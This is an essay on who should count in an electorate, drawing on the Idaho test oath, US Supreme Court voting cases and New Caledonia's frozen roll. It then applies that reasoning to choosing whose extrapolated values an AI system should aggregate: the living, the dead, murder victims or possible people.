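The Moral Machine left people out by accident, but governments have done it deliberately. In the 1880s, the Idaho Territory's legislature stopped Mormons from voting because of what their church taught about marriage. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has long limited the vote in its provincial elections to people who settled there before 1998 and their descendants. Although only Idaho's rule was based on moral views, both rules arose from worry about how the excluded people would vote.

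### Idaho's test oath

The Mormon church then taught plural marriage, in which a man has several wives. Mormons were an overwhelming majority in neighbouring Utah but always a minority in Idaho. Gibbs (1953), in *Mormonism in Idaho Politics, 1880-1890*, says that peculiar conditions made their minority position in Idaho advantageous. A minority that votes together can decide who governs. If 25 of 100 voters all support one side, that side needs only 26 of the other 75 votes for a majority, but it needs 38 if the 25 can't vote.

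The University of Idaho Library's *Idaho Test Oath* (1996) describes the law as a Republican attempt to disenfranchise a quarter of the voters, after an alliance of Mormons and Democrats lost control of the territory in 1882. To register, a voter had to swear that he was not a polygamist and that he would never encourage polygamy, even privately. He also had to swear that he belonged to no organisation that taught its members to commit polygamy or any other crime. A Mormon who had one wife and disapproved of polygamy couldn't truthfully take this oath unless he left his church.

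Estimates of how many people lost the vote vary. Access Genealogy's *Idaho Since 1890, Political*, a reprinted state history, gives figures for 1893 that add up to 4,900 Mormon voters in four counties. Today in Mormon History's *140 years ago today* (2025), a blog post that takes its number from older books, gives a total of about 2,000.

The governor gave a different reason for the law. According to Access Genealogy's *The Mormon Question*, he objected less to the few known plural marriages than to Mormon leaders who taught that laws against polygamy violated religious liberty. He thought any group could use this argument to justify crimes. But the leaders' argument was a claim about the constitution, and a court could reject it without taking away anyone's vote.

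The oath also did little to keep polygamy illegal. Federal law banned polygamy in all the territories, so Idaho's voters couldn't have legalised it. And if the other three quarters of voters opposed polygamy, they would have won any vote on it without the oath. The better argument for the oath is that Mormons in the southern counties might have elected officials who refused to enforce the ban. But the oath also kept Mormons out of every other decision, including which party ran the territory.

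*Shepherd v. Grimmett*, an Idaho court opinion of 1892, says that many Mormons tried to get round the law by making a "pretended withdrawal" from the church just before the election of 1888 and then registering. After Idaho became a state, its legislature required voters to swear that they had not belonged to such an organisation since 1 January 1888. This disqualified everyone who had left the church later that year, including anyone who had sincerely rejected its teaching. A newspaper report headed *Unconstitutional* says that a district judge struck down the new oath, but the restrictions lasted until the legislature removed them in 1893. A clause against Mormon voters stayed in the state constitution until 1982.

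### The Supreme Court upholds the oath

In 1889 a grand jury indicted Samuel Davis and others for conspiring to register by taking the oath while they belonged to the church. A jury convicted him, and the judge ordered him to pay $500 or spend up to 250 days in jail. Davis argued that the law was invalid, and lost. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Beason* (1890), Justice Stephen Field gave four main reasons:

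1. Polygamy is a crime, so people who teach or encourage it are helping others to commit a crime.
2. The First Amendment protects religious belief and worship, but it doesn't excuse crimes. Otherwise a sect could practise human sacrifice.
3. Congress had let the territories set reasonable qualifications for voters, subject to a few limits, such as a ban on excluding citizens because of race. None of these limits protected Mormons.
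4. Congress had already taken the vote from polygamists themselves, but this didn't stop Idaho from also excluding people who encouraged polygamy.

The first reason doesn't cover Davis's situation very well. The oath excluded church members even if they had never encouraged anyone to marry a second wife, and Field treated membership as advocacy.

He also said that the oath would prevent people from using their votes "to defeat the criminal laws of the country". But voting is how people in a democracy change criminal laws. Telling a neighbour to take a second wife is encouraging a crime, but voting for a candidate who would legalise polygamy is not. If a legislature may treat the two alike, it can ban a practice and then take the vote from anyone who might support repealing the ban.

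Suppose the village's 60 meat eaters make it a crime to free a farm animal. They then disenfranchise 30 of the 40 vegetarians for belonging to a group that encourages people to free animals. Some years later, 24 of the meat eaters are persuaded to oppose the law, but they don't join the group. Of the 100 villagers, 64 now oppose the law, but only 34 of them can vote, so it survives by 36 to 34. By disenfranchising the group's members, the meat eaters have protected their law from arguments that have persuaded most of the village.

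### The Court changes its mind

The Court took a very different view in the case of Sergeant Carrington, who had joined the army from Alabama in 1946. In 1962 he moved to El Paso, Texas, where he bought a house, ran a small business and paid property taxes. But the Texas constitution let soldiers vote only in the county where they had lived when they enlisted, so he could not vote in Texas while he remained in the army.

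Texas feared that soldiers at a large base could take over a small town's elections. A commander who disliked the local police or schools might influence how his men voted, and soldiers who didn't expect to stay might vote against taxes and public investment. Texas also argued that most soldiers were only passing through.

In *Carrington v. Rash* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not exclude people from the electorate "because of the way they may vote". Texas could require soldiers to be permanent residents in order to vote, but it had to let them prove that they were, as it already did for students and hospital patients.

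Justice John Harlan argued in dissent that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, was never meant to control who could vote in state elections. He also thought Texas could reasonably treat all soldiers as temporary residents, since most of them were, instead of investigating each one. That might save officials some work, but it is a weak reason to deny the vote for years to a man who owns a house and a business in the town. Harlan's appeal to civilian control of the military is stronger, because a commander has a power over his men that an ordinary employer lacks. A secret ballot would reduce the danger that he uses this power to sway their votes, and it would not exclude anyone.

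The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the Idaho oath in *Romer v. Evans* (1996). Colorado's voters had amended the state constitution to stop any city or state body from protecting gay, lesbian and bisexual people against discrimination. Gay people could still vote, but they could no longer win this protection from a city council without first persuading the whole state to amend its constitution again. The Court struck down the amendment six to three.

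In his dissent in the same U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Antonin Scalia called the amendment a modest attempt to preserve traditional sexual morals. He said people may disapprove of conduct such as murder, polygamy or cruelty to animals, and he relied on *Davis* as precedent. The majority divided the old ruling into three parts and replied that much of it was no longer good law.

| Reason for denying the vote | Example from Idaho | The majority's view in *Romer* |
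|---|---|---|
| Advocating a practice | A man who recommends polygamy | No longer allowed |
| Belonging to a group | A church member with one wife | Very unlikely to survive strict review by a court |
| A felony conviction | A convicted polygamist | Still allowed |

*Carrington* and *Romer* together support the principle that a state may require voters to be a certain age and to actually live there, but may not deny people the vote because of what they believe or how it expects them to vote. The majority can still turn its moral views into law. Idaho, for example, may ban polygamy, but it has to let people who favour polygamy vote to repeal the ban.

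### People with criminal convictions

The principle is harder to apply to people with criminal convictions. In *Richardson v. Ramirez* (1974), which the *Romer* majority cited with approval, the Supreme Court allowed California to deny them the vote even after they had finished their sentences. The Court relied on a passage in the Fourteenth Amendment that accepts crime as a reason for denying the vote.

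Suppose 52 of a town's 100 adults want to legalise a drug and 48 want to keep it illegal. Ten of the 52 have felony convictions for possessing it. If the town takes away those ten people's votes, for whatever reason, the ban survives by 48 to 42. People who use a drug are more likely than others to think it should be legal, so taking away their votes as punishment helps to keep the ban in place.

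In American law, whether a voting restriction is constitutional can depend on why it was adopted. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes. The provision didn't mention race, but Alabama had adopted it to keep Black people from voting. States may still disenfranchise people for their crimes, but not as a way to exclude a race.

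Alabama's politicians had been open about what they wanted. Their successors know that a court may read what they say, so they have good reason to keep such aims to themselves. If judges looked only at effects instead, they would rule out too much, because almost every voting rule affects some views more than others. Even an age limit can change the result, as the village's vote on same-sex marriage showed.

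The choice between the two tests also depends on what the vote is for. If the vote is meant as evidence of whether the drug should be legal, it is equally biased whatever the lawmakers' motives were. If it is meant to be a fair procedure, motives matter more, because a town that disenfranchises people to win a vote treats them worse than one that sincerely thinks they have forfeited a right. But all ten have to obey the drug law, and they can reasonably ask why they should lose their say in changing it because they broke it.

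### New Caledonia's frozen electorate

The Kanak, New Caledonia's indigenous people, are now a minority there, and most of them support independence from France. Many residents of European descent want to stay French. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 gave the islands more self-government and restricted who could vote for their new institutions, so that later arrivals couldn't outvote the Kanak.

The news agency AFP's *Provinciales en Nouvelle-Calédonie* explains the rule, which has been in its present form since 2007. Provincial elections are open only to people who registered before 1998, people who meet a ten-year residence condition, and the descendants of both. Someone who moved from France after 1998 can't vote in them, however long they stay. The elections fill three provincial assemblies, some of whose members form a 54-seat Congress that passes local laws and elects the government. The restricted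 electorate therefore controls all of these institutions.

The rule excluded about one in 13 people on the general electoral roll from provincial elections in 1999 and about one in five by 2023, according to French government figures. Some of those excluded were born in New Caledonia. A French law passed in 2026 admitted 10,575 people born there, and the Constitutional Council upheld it on 28 May, as Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reported.

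The roll had about 169,000 names in 2019. By June 2026 it had 192,552, according to the official count in Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). The people admitted by the new law account for less than half of the increase. Most of the others were presumably existing voters' descendants who had turned 18. The electorate therefore changes over time as each generation of voters' children replaces the last.

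### Riots and a failed agreement

In 2024 the French government tried to give the vote to everyone who had lived in New Caledonia for more than ten years. Riots that broke out in May left 14 people dead and caused more than €2 billion in damage, according to AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The change never took effect.

Talks at Bougival, near Paris, produced a new proposal in July 2025. Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) explains that the proposal would have replaced the Nouméa Accord and created a State of New Caledonia within the French Republic, with its own nationality. France would have kept control of defence, the currency, the police and the courts, at least at first. The Southern Province, where the parties that want to stay French are strongest, would have gained seats in the Congress. This would have shifted power towards those parties without adding anyone to the electoral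 roll.

The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected the plan. The French Senate approved it in February 2026, but on 2 April the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 for a motion to reject it without debate. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence deputy from New Caledonia, had proposed the motion. Even if parliament had approved the plan, New Caledonia's voters would have had to accept it, so the two sides could still have argued about who should vote on it.

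The provincial elections were held on 28 June 2026 under the old rule, with the 10,575 new voters. The parties that want New Caledonia to stay French hoped to win a majority in the Congress without allies for the first time. Early projections gave them 24 of the 54 seats, four short of a majority (Tastan Sevinc 2026, *Pro-France loyalists lead in New Caledonia's Southern Province election as turnout falls*). They might well have won those four seats if more recent arrivals had been able to vote.

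The rules for allocating seats mattered too. In the Southern Province, the same parties won about half the votes but were on course for 28 of the 40 seats. AFP explains that a list needs votes from 5 per cent of all registered voters to win seats, and that the method of allocating the remaining seats favours large lists. At the overall turnout of 63.7 per cent, a list needs nearly 8 per cent of the votes cast to win any seats.

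The French government had hoped for a new agreement by the end of the year. But on 24 November the minister for overseas territories, Naïma Moutchou, told Tjibaou that she had no mandate to organise a break with France, according to DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou*. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reported that New Caledonia's politicians did not want to resume negotiations before the French president's term ended. Moutchou said this didn't mean nothing would change, and proposed amending the law that governs the territory's institutions. At the end of 2026, recent arrivals still couldn't vote in provincial elections.

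### What the freeze protects and what it costs

New Caledonia's rule would probably fail the test in *Carrington*. Supporters of the freeze fear that recent arrivals will outvote the Kanak, much as Texas feared that soldiers would outvote a small town. Someone who moved to New Caledonia in 1999 can't vote however long they stay, just as Carrington couldn't however long he lived in El Paso.

But the two cases differ in important ways. France once ruled the islands as a colony, and people from France can move there freely. Without some limit on who can vote, France could add voters who oppose independence by encouraging people to move, even if no Kanak changed their mind. Texas had no similar dispute with the army. Independence would also be very hard to reverse, so a group that loses a vote on it can't expect to win the next one. A Kanak voter told AFP on election day that his grandparents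 had fought for the right to vote. If more recent arrivals could vote too, Kanaks would keep that right, but their votes could have much less effect on the result.

The freeze doesn't guarantee that supporters of independence will win. Kanak turnout has traditionally been lower, and the independence parties were divided in 2026. A party founded to represent people from Wallis and Futuna, another French territory, supports neither side and could hold the balance in the Congress. The freeze protects the Kanak from losing power through migration, but their parties still have to persuade people to vote for them.

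The restriction seriously harms the people it excludes, especially those born in the islands, who never chose to move there. Admitting those born there was a sensible change, because it removed much of the unfairness without letting migration decide the islands' future. A ten-year residence rule would go further, but it would only delay the effect of migration on the vote.

The case for the freeze is strongest for votes on independence and much weaker for ordinary laws. On 23 November 2026, for example, New Caledonia's government adopted a draft law to abolish inheritance and gift taxes, which DNC says bring in nearly two billion Pacific francs a year. A nurse who arrived from Marseille in 1999 may rely on services these taxes fund, but she cannot vote for the Congress that will decide whether to abolish them.

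## Which population should count: the living, the dead or everyone who might have lived

New Caledonia uses a past cutoff date for voter eligibility so that migration doesn't decide its elections. Someone designing an aggregate view could likewise count the population as of a past date, so that killers can't decide the result. She could also keep counting murder victims after they die, or count people who never existed. Each option keeps the counting rule but changes whose views are counted.

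| Base population | Elimination | Addition | Ordinary births and deaths | Moral change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | Works | Works | Change the result | Shows up at once |
| Everyone alive at a fixed past date | Works only before the date | Works only before the date | No effect | Limited to people on the list |
| Everyone who has ever lived | Works only by preventing births | Works, but takes more people | Births change the result, deaths don't | Very slow |
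| Everyone who would be alive but for wrongdoing | Fails until the victims would have died anyway | Works, unless it counts as wrongdoing | Change the result | Shows up, but someone must estimate the victims' views |
| All possible people | Fails | Fails | No effect | No effect |

### Why Yudkowsky counts the living

Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive when the AI runs and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anybody else. Arbital uses mammals to explain why a list that may be too short is safer than one that may be too long. If people would care about mammals after enough thought, their extrapolated wishes will protect the animals. But if the designers mistakenly count mammals from the start, people may be unable to correct the mistake, because the mammals could outvote them. The mammals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, such as a wish to become godlike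 rulers over other animals that suffer.

Arbital acknowledges that similar reasoning would support counting only the people who build the AI, since they could also add everyone else later. Its case for counting all living humans therefore relies on fairness among people who can help the project, tolerate it or get angry at being left out. Other mammals can do none of these things, but someone who wants to protect them can use her own share of influence to do so.

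But young children and uncontacted tribes can't support or oppose an AI either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and because their relatives might take offence. Much of this applies to a woman murdered a week before the AI runs. She would have lived in that future, and her relatives have at least as much reason to take offence. The best remaining reason for excluding her is that "everyone alive" is a simple rule for rivals to agree on. They could probably agree to add recent murder victims as well, since none of them wants to be murdered to keep his views from being counted.

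### Everyone alive at a fixed date

If the designer counts everyone who was alive on some past date, including those who have since died, nobody has a reason to kill any of them to change the result. The village's majority stays at 60 to 40 however many people the poisoner kills. Later births and copies make no difference either. The date has to be in the past when the designer announces it, or killers will act before it arrives. For coherent extrapolated volition, any date before 2004 would do, because nobody could have killed to influence a plan that Yudkowsky had not yet published.

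Wei Dai, who told the story of Dr. Evil, considered a list from about 2000 and asked how far back to go. That list favours groups that had many children between 1900 and 2000. A list from 1900 avoids that but favours groups that grew in the nineteenth century. He asked why Dr. Evil's increase in his own numbers is any less legitimate than these earlier gains. A list from 1900 would also include many descendants of settlers in the Americas and few descendants of the people they displaced, because disease and conquest destroyed most of the indigenous population after 1492.

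This objection is weaker if the list is only meant to stop people from killing for influence. The date then has to be early enough that nobody was trying to influence the count, and the designer needn't claim that the population of 2003 came about fairly. No date would give her a population with a fair history, but that is no reason to prefer the people now alive, whose numbers also depend on past conquests and birth rates.

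A worse problem is that the list goes out of date. By 2026, a list made in 2003 would leave out roughly a third of the people alive. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years.

Hibbard asks whether we would want our present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. A designer can reduce this danger by keeping the same people on the list and updating their views for as long as they live, but those views become fixed when they die. If the villagers on the list die with a 60 to 40 majority believing that eating animals is permissible, and all 100 of their grandchildren think it is wrong, the list's majority view is still that it is permissible.

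Hibbard suggests letting the people on the list decide by consensus whom to add, which could admit new generations and new kinds of beings. But members could refuse to admit newcomers who would vote against them. The designer could instead use a moving date and always count the people who were alive ten years ago. Killing people would then take ten years to change the aggregate view, which might deter someone impatient but not a government willing to wait. The survivors might also abandon the old list and draw up their own, much as they can rigidify "good" on themselves.

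### Everyone who has ever lived

Counting everyone who has ever lived avoids the choice of a date. It also makes it harder to change the aggregate view by adding people. About 100 billion people have lived, so Dr. Evil's trillion copies would leave everybody else with about 9 per cent of the weight, compared with 0.9 per cent if only the living counted.

Killing someone wouldn't remove them from a population that includes everyone who has ever lived, but it would prevent them from having more children. If somebody kills 20 supporters of a view who would each have had two children with the same view, the view loses 40 future supporters. Such losses would take a long time to matter in a population of 100 billion.

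The living would have little influence either, so the aggregate view could still favor practices that everyone alive rejects. Extrapolating the views of the dead might solve this, since people who accepted slavery might have rejected it if they had known more. According to Arbital, the extrapolated wishes of the dead are less likely to be alien than those of animals or beings from other planets. But an AI would have to reconstruct the minds of billions of people who left no writing. Otherwise proxies would have to represent them, as with Baum's farm animals, and whoever chose the proxies for 90 billion dead people would control the result.

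If someone wants to satisfy people's desires no matter when they have them, how much should a desire's importance depend on how long a person holds it? *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* discusses this question. If longer-held views carry more weight, killing becomes effective again. Suppose each villager forms a view about eating animals at 20 and keeps it until dying at 80. The 60 meat eaters will hold theirs for a total of 3,600 years and the 40 vegetarians for 2,400. If someone poisons all the meat eaters when they are 30, their total falls to 600 years and the vegetarians win. Giving each person the same weight, however short their life, avoids this problem.

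### Everyone who would be alive but for wrongdoing

The most direct fix is to count the people who were killed. If the village counts the 21 people who were poisoned, its majority returns to 60 to 40. It doesn't also have to count everyone who died of old age.

This repair also stops counting a murder victim's vote when she would have died anyway. A woman murdered at 30 might count for another 50 years, and a man murdered at 85 for only a few. The designers of an AI like Hibbard's could use this rule to decide how long to keep a victim's last scores. The rule also answers the objection that we would have to count the Carthaginians, since the people Rome killed in 146 BC would have died more than 2,000 years ago anyway.

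Taken literally, though, "everyone who would be alive but for wrongdoing" includes the children and grandchildren that murder victims never had, and excludes people who exist only because of some past wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Wars and conquests have changed who met whom at least as much. Without them, nearly everyone now alive might never have existed, and the views to be counted would be those of billions of other people whom nobody can identify.

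A sensible version adds identifiable victims to the count and removes nobody. A killer who waits can still gain, because this version ignores the children the victims would have had. Suppose the victims were meat eaters, and births and deaths keep the living population at 40 vegetarians and 39 meat eaters. The meat eaters have a majority as long as at least two victims would still have been alive. When only one would, the vote is tied, and when none would, the vegetarians win.

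The designer also has to decide what counts as wrongdoing. She can't leave this to the present aggregate view, because the regime with the mines would say that it executed traitors lawfully, and a majority of its surviving subjects might agree. She has to judge on her own authority that killing people for their opinions is wrong. Few moral judgements would be safer to build in, but other cases are less obvious, such as soldiers who died in an unjust war or patients who died because a government closed their hospital. She could leave these out and still remove most of the reward for murdering dissenters.

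### All possible people

Killing people who hold a view reduces the number of actual people who hold it, but if the base population is every human being who could exist, nobody can add or remove anyone. A designer who could make sense of this population would have the most complete protection against manipulation by others.

Wei Dai objects that someone first has to say which possible minds are human. One way is to choose a typical human mind and include every mind similar enough to it, but the choice of typical mind then determines the result. Suppose minds differ only in how much weight they give to animals' suffering, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the designer includes every possible mind within 20 points of her typical one. If she spreads them evenly over that range, choosing a typical mind at 30 gives an average of 30, and choosing one at 70 gives an average of 70.

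If the typical mind is defined as the average living person, killers can change it by choosing whom to kill. Suppose 60 villagers are at 30 on a scale of ethical views and 40 are at 70. The average is 46, but if the 60 are killed, it rises to 70.

Even a perfect definition of "human" would not settle how to weight possible people. For almost any moral view one possible person could hold, another could hold the opposite. Counting possible people therefore cannot establish an aggregate view until somebody decides how much weight each kind of person gets, and that decision could favour either side.

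Yudkowsky considers imaginary populations as a fallback if humanity's extrapolated wishes turn out badly. The AI might extrapolate an idealised generic human, or an invented civilisation of genetically diverse and unusually nice people. He warns that programmers might keep trying populations until they liked the result, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries, which by his calculation gives them log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits. But this measures only the number of options. If the three populations differ greatly, choosing between them could decide everything the programmers care about.

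Counting only the people who will exist in the future is less extreme. Baum thinks the stakes are high, because future generations could vastly outnumber us and an AI that ignores them might let us use up what they need. But the AI's decisions will affect who exists. Baum gives the example of "posthumans", people whom technology has greatly enhanced. Whether they ever exist depends largely on whether we count them. Most Americans in one poll opposed a range of such enhancements, so if posthumans have no standing, humanity may decide never to create them. If they do have standing, their wish to exist counts against our wish to stay as we are.

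### Whether the dead have claims

Counting murder victims' views removes a motive for murder, which is a good reason to count them even if we owe the dead nothing. The case would be stronger if the victims had a claim to be counted, but it isn't obvious that they do, since dead people can't be disappointed by the result.

Joel Feinberg argues in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people can suffer harm without knowing it. Someone who spreads lies about a man far from where he lives damages his reputation even if he never finds out. Feinberg thinks the same lies can harm him if they spread after he dies, because his interest in his reputation can outlast him.

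George Pitcher argues in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the living person, before death, suffers such a harm, not the corpse. This doesn't require later events to cause earlier ones. If the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would have been true while Reagan was in office that he was the second-to-last president. Likewise, if the village bans meat after the poisoning, it was true while the victims were alive that their side would lose.

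The main objection is that people aren't always worse off when the world goes against their wishes. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and hoping that she recovers. If she recovers long after he has forgotten her, this hardly makes his life better. Most ethical views are about other people or animals, so people needn't be harmed when their views are defeated. Even if they are harmed, living voters on the losing side suffer the same harm and have no right to win. The victims' better complaint is that they were entitled to take part and the killer prevented them. They had that entitlement while they were alive, so the complaint doesn't depend on harm after death.

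Someone might reply that wishes stop mattering when nobody has them any more. According to Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit holds that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, such as his own youthful desire to be a poet. Since the dead no longer care about anything, it may seem that their wishes don't matter either. Luper says that this argument is equivocal and that Parfit isn't committed to its conclusion. For voting, death certainly differs from a change of mind, because a villager who changes her mind about eating animals replaces her old view with a new one, while a murdered villager never gave hers up.

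Krister Bykvist argues that people who care about satisfying preferences can deny that every abandoned preference must be satisfied without dismissing preferences merely because they are past. This supports counting the murder victims' views, but it may support counting too many others, since nearly everyone who died naturally also kept some views to the end. The village would therefore need a further reason to count the people who were poisoned and not their great-grandparents. The best reason is that the great-grandparents had a full lifetime in which their views counted.

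Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, shows that a general rule for past wishes is hard to find. Past wishes about the present can come true, as deathbed wishes sometimes do. We could ignore them by valuing only the pleasure people get from having their wishes satisfied. But then a father's wish for his daughters to be happy would count only if he learned that they were. That rule would also remove most of the value of satisfying ethical views.

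The alternative is to give past wishes the same weight as present ones of equal strength. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of Tom, who doesn't mind whether he sells the house where he grew up. His sister used to feel strongly that he should keep it, but now has a mild wish for him to sell. Equal treatment favours keeping the house, although neither of them now wants that. In a more extreme case, the choice is between a world of people who are getting some of what they want and an empty world that matches the wishes of people who have all died. Equal treatment implies that we should choose the empty world if the dead had strong enough wishes. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this hard to accept, and it is a serious objection to giving all the dead a permanent vote.

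Tim Mulgan argues in *The Place of the Dead in Liberal Political Philosophy* (1999) that liberals have neglected the dead. Liberals want people to be free to pursue their own idea of a good life, and for many people this includes what happens to their family, religion or land after they die. The main objection, which comes from Jefferson, is that only the living have to live under the rules. Liberal states already compromise by enforcing wills within limits. English and American law, for example, traditionally let a will tie up property only for about the lifetime of somebody alive at the time plus 21 years. Counting murder victims until they would have died anyway is a similar compromise.

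### Taking away the murderer's vote

Another response to killing is forfeiture, in which a criminal loses what he would have gained from the crime. The best-known case is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer had left most of his property to his grandson Elmer, who was 16. Elmer feared that his grandfather would change the will, so he poisoned him. Neither the will nor the law on wills said that a murderer couldn't inherit. Judge Robert Earl held that Elmer could not have the property anyway, because nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge John Clinton Gray disagreed. He thought the court had to apply the law as written, and that taking the property added a second punishment to the one Elmer had already received.

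Under Earl's principle, a murderer should lose his vote. This does little to undo the crime's effect on the result. If one of the 40 vegetarians in the village of 100 kills all 60 meat eaters, taking away his vote still leaves 39 vegetarians and no meat eaters.

| Rule | Votes against eating animals | Votes for allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Count all survivors | 40 | 0 |
| Cancel the killer's vote | 39 | 0 |
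| Cancel the vote of everyone who shares his view | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the victims' votes | 40 | 60 |
| Restore the victims' votes and cancel the killer's | 39 | 60 |

Taking away an heir's inheritance denies him what he killed for, but the vegetarian who loses his vote still gets his ban on eating animals, by 39 to 0. If he only wants a majority, losing his vote means he has to kill 22 people instead of 21, so a killer who knew about the rule might simply kill one more person.

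Cancelling all 40 votes would be unjust to the 39 survivors who did nothing wrong. Since a 2011 reform, English law has made a similar distinction by treating a killer who loses an inheritance as if he had died before his victim, so that his innocent children can inherit in his place. Collective forfeiture would also be easy to abuse. A vegetarian could murder one of his allies, frame the meat eaters for it and win by 39 to 0 with a single death. He couldn't do this if victims' votes were restored instead, because the meat eaters would keep their votes even if he framed them.

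Arbital describes a form of forfeiture that doesn't require a crime. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes favour. The project's contributors, represented by their own extrapolated wishes, can then approve or reject the result, but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would have them ignore everyone else if they had the power to. Arbital calls this poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can't complain when the designers leave him out.

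This would probably exclude Dr. Evil and any survivors who share his contempt for other people. It wouldn't exclude the 39 innocent vegetarians, and it shouldn't, but it also wouldn't restore the 60 missing votes. Because it depends on what people would do with power rather than what they have done, it could also exclude some of the victims.

Restoring the victims' votes and cancelling the killer's makes the result 60 to 39 for allowing people to eat animals. The correction matters a great deal if a powerful AI will act on the result for centuries, but it may matter very little in the village, because everyone who wanted to eat animals is dead.
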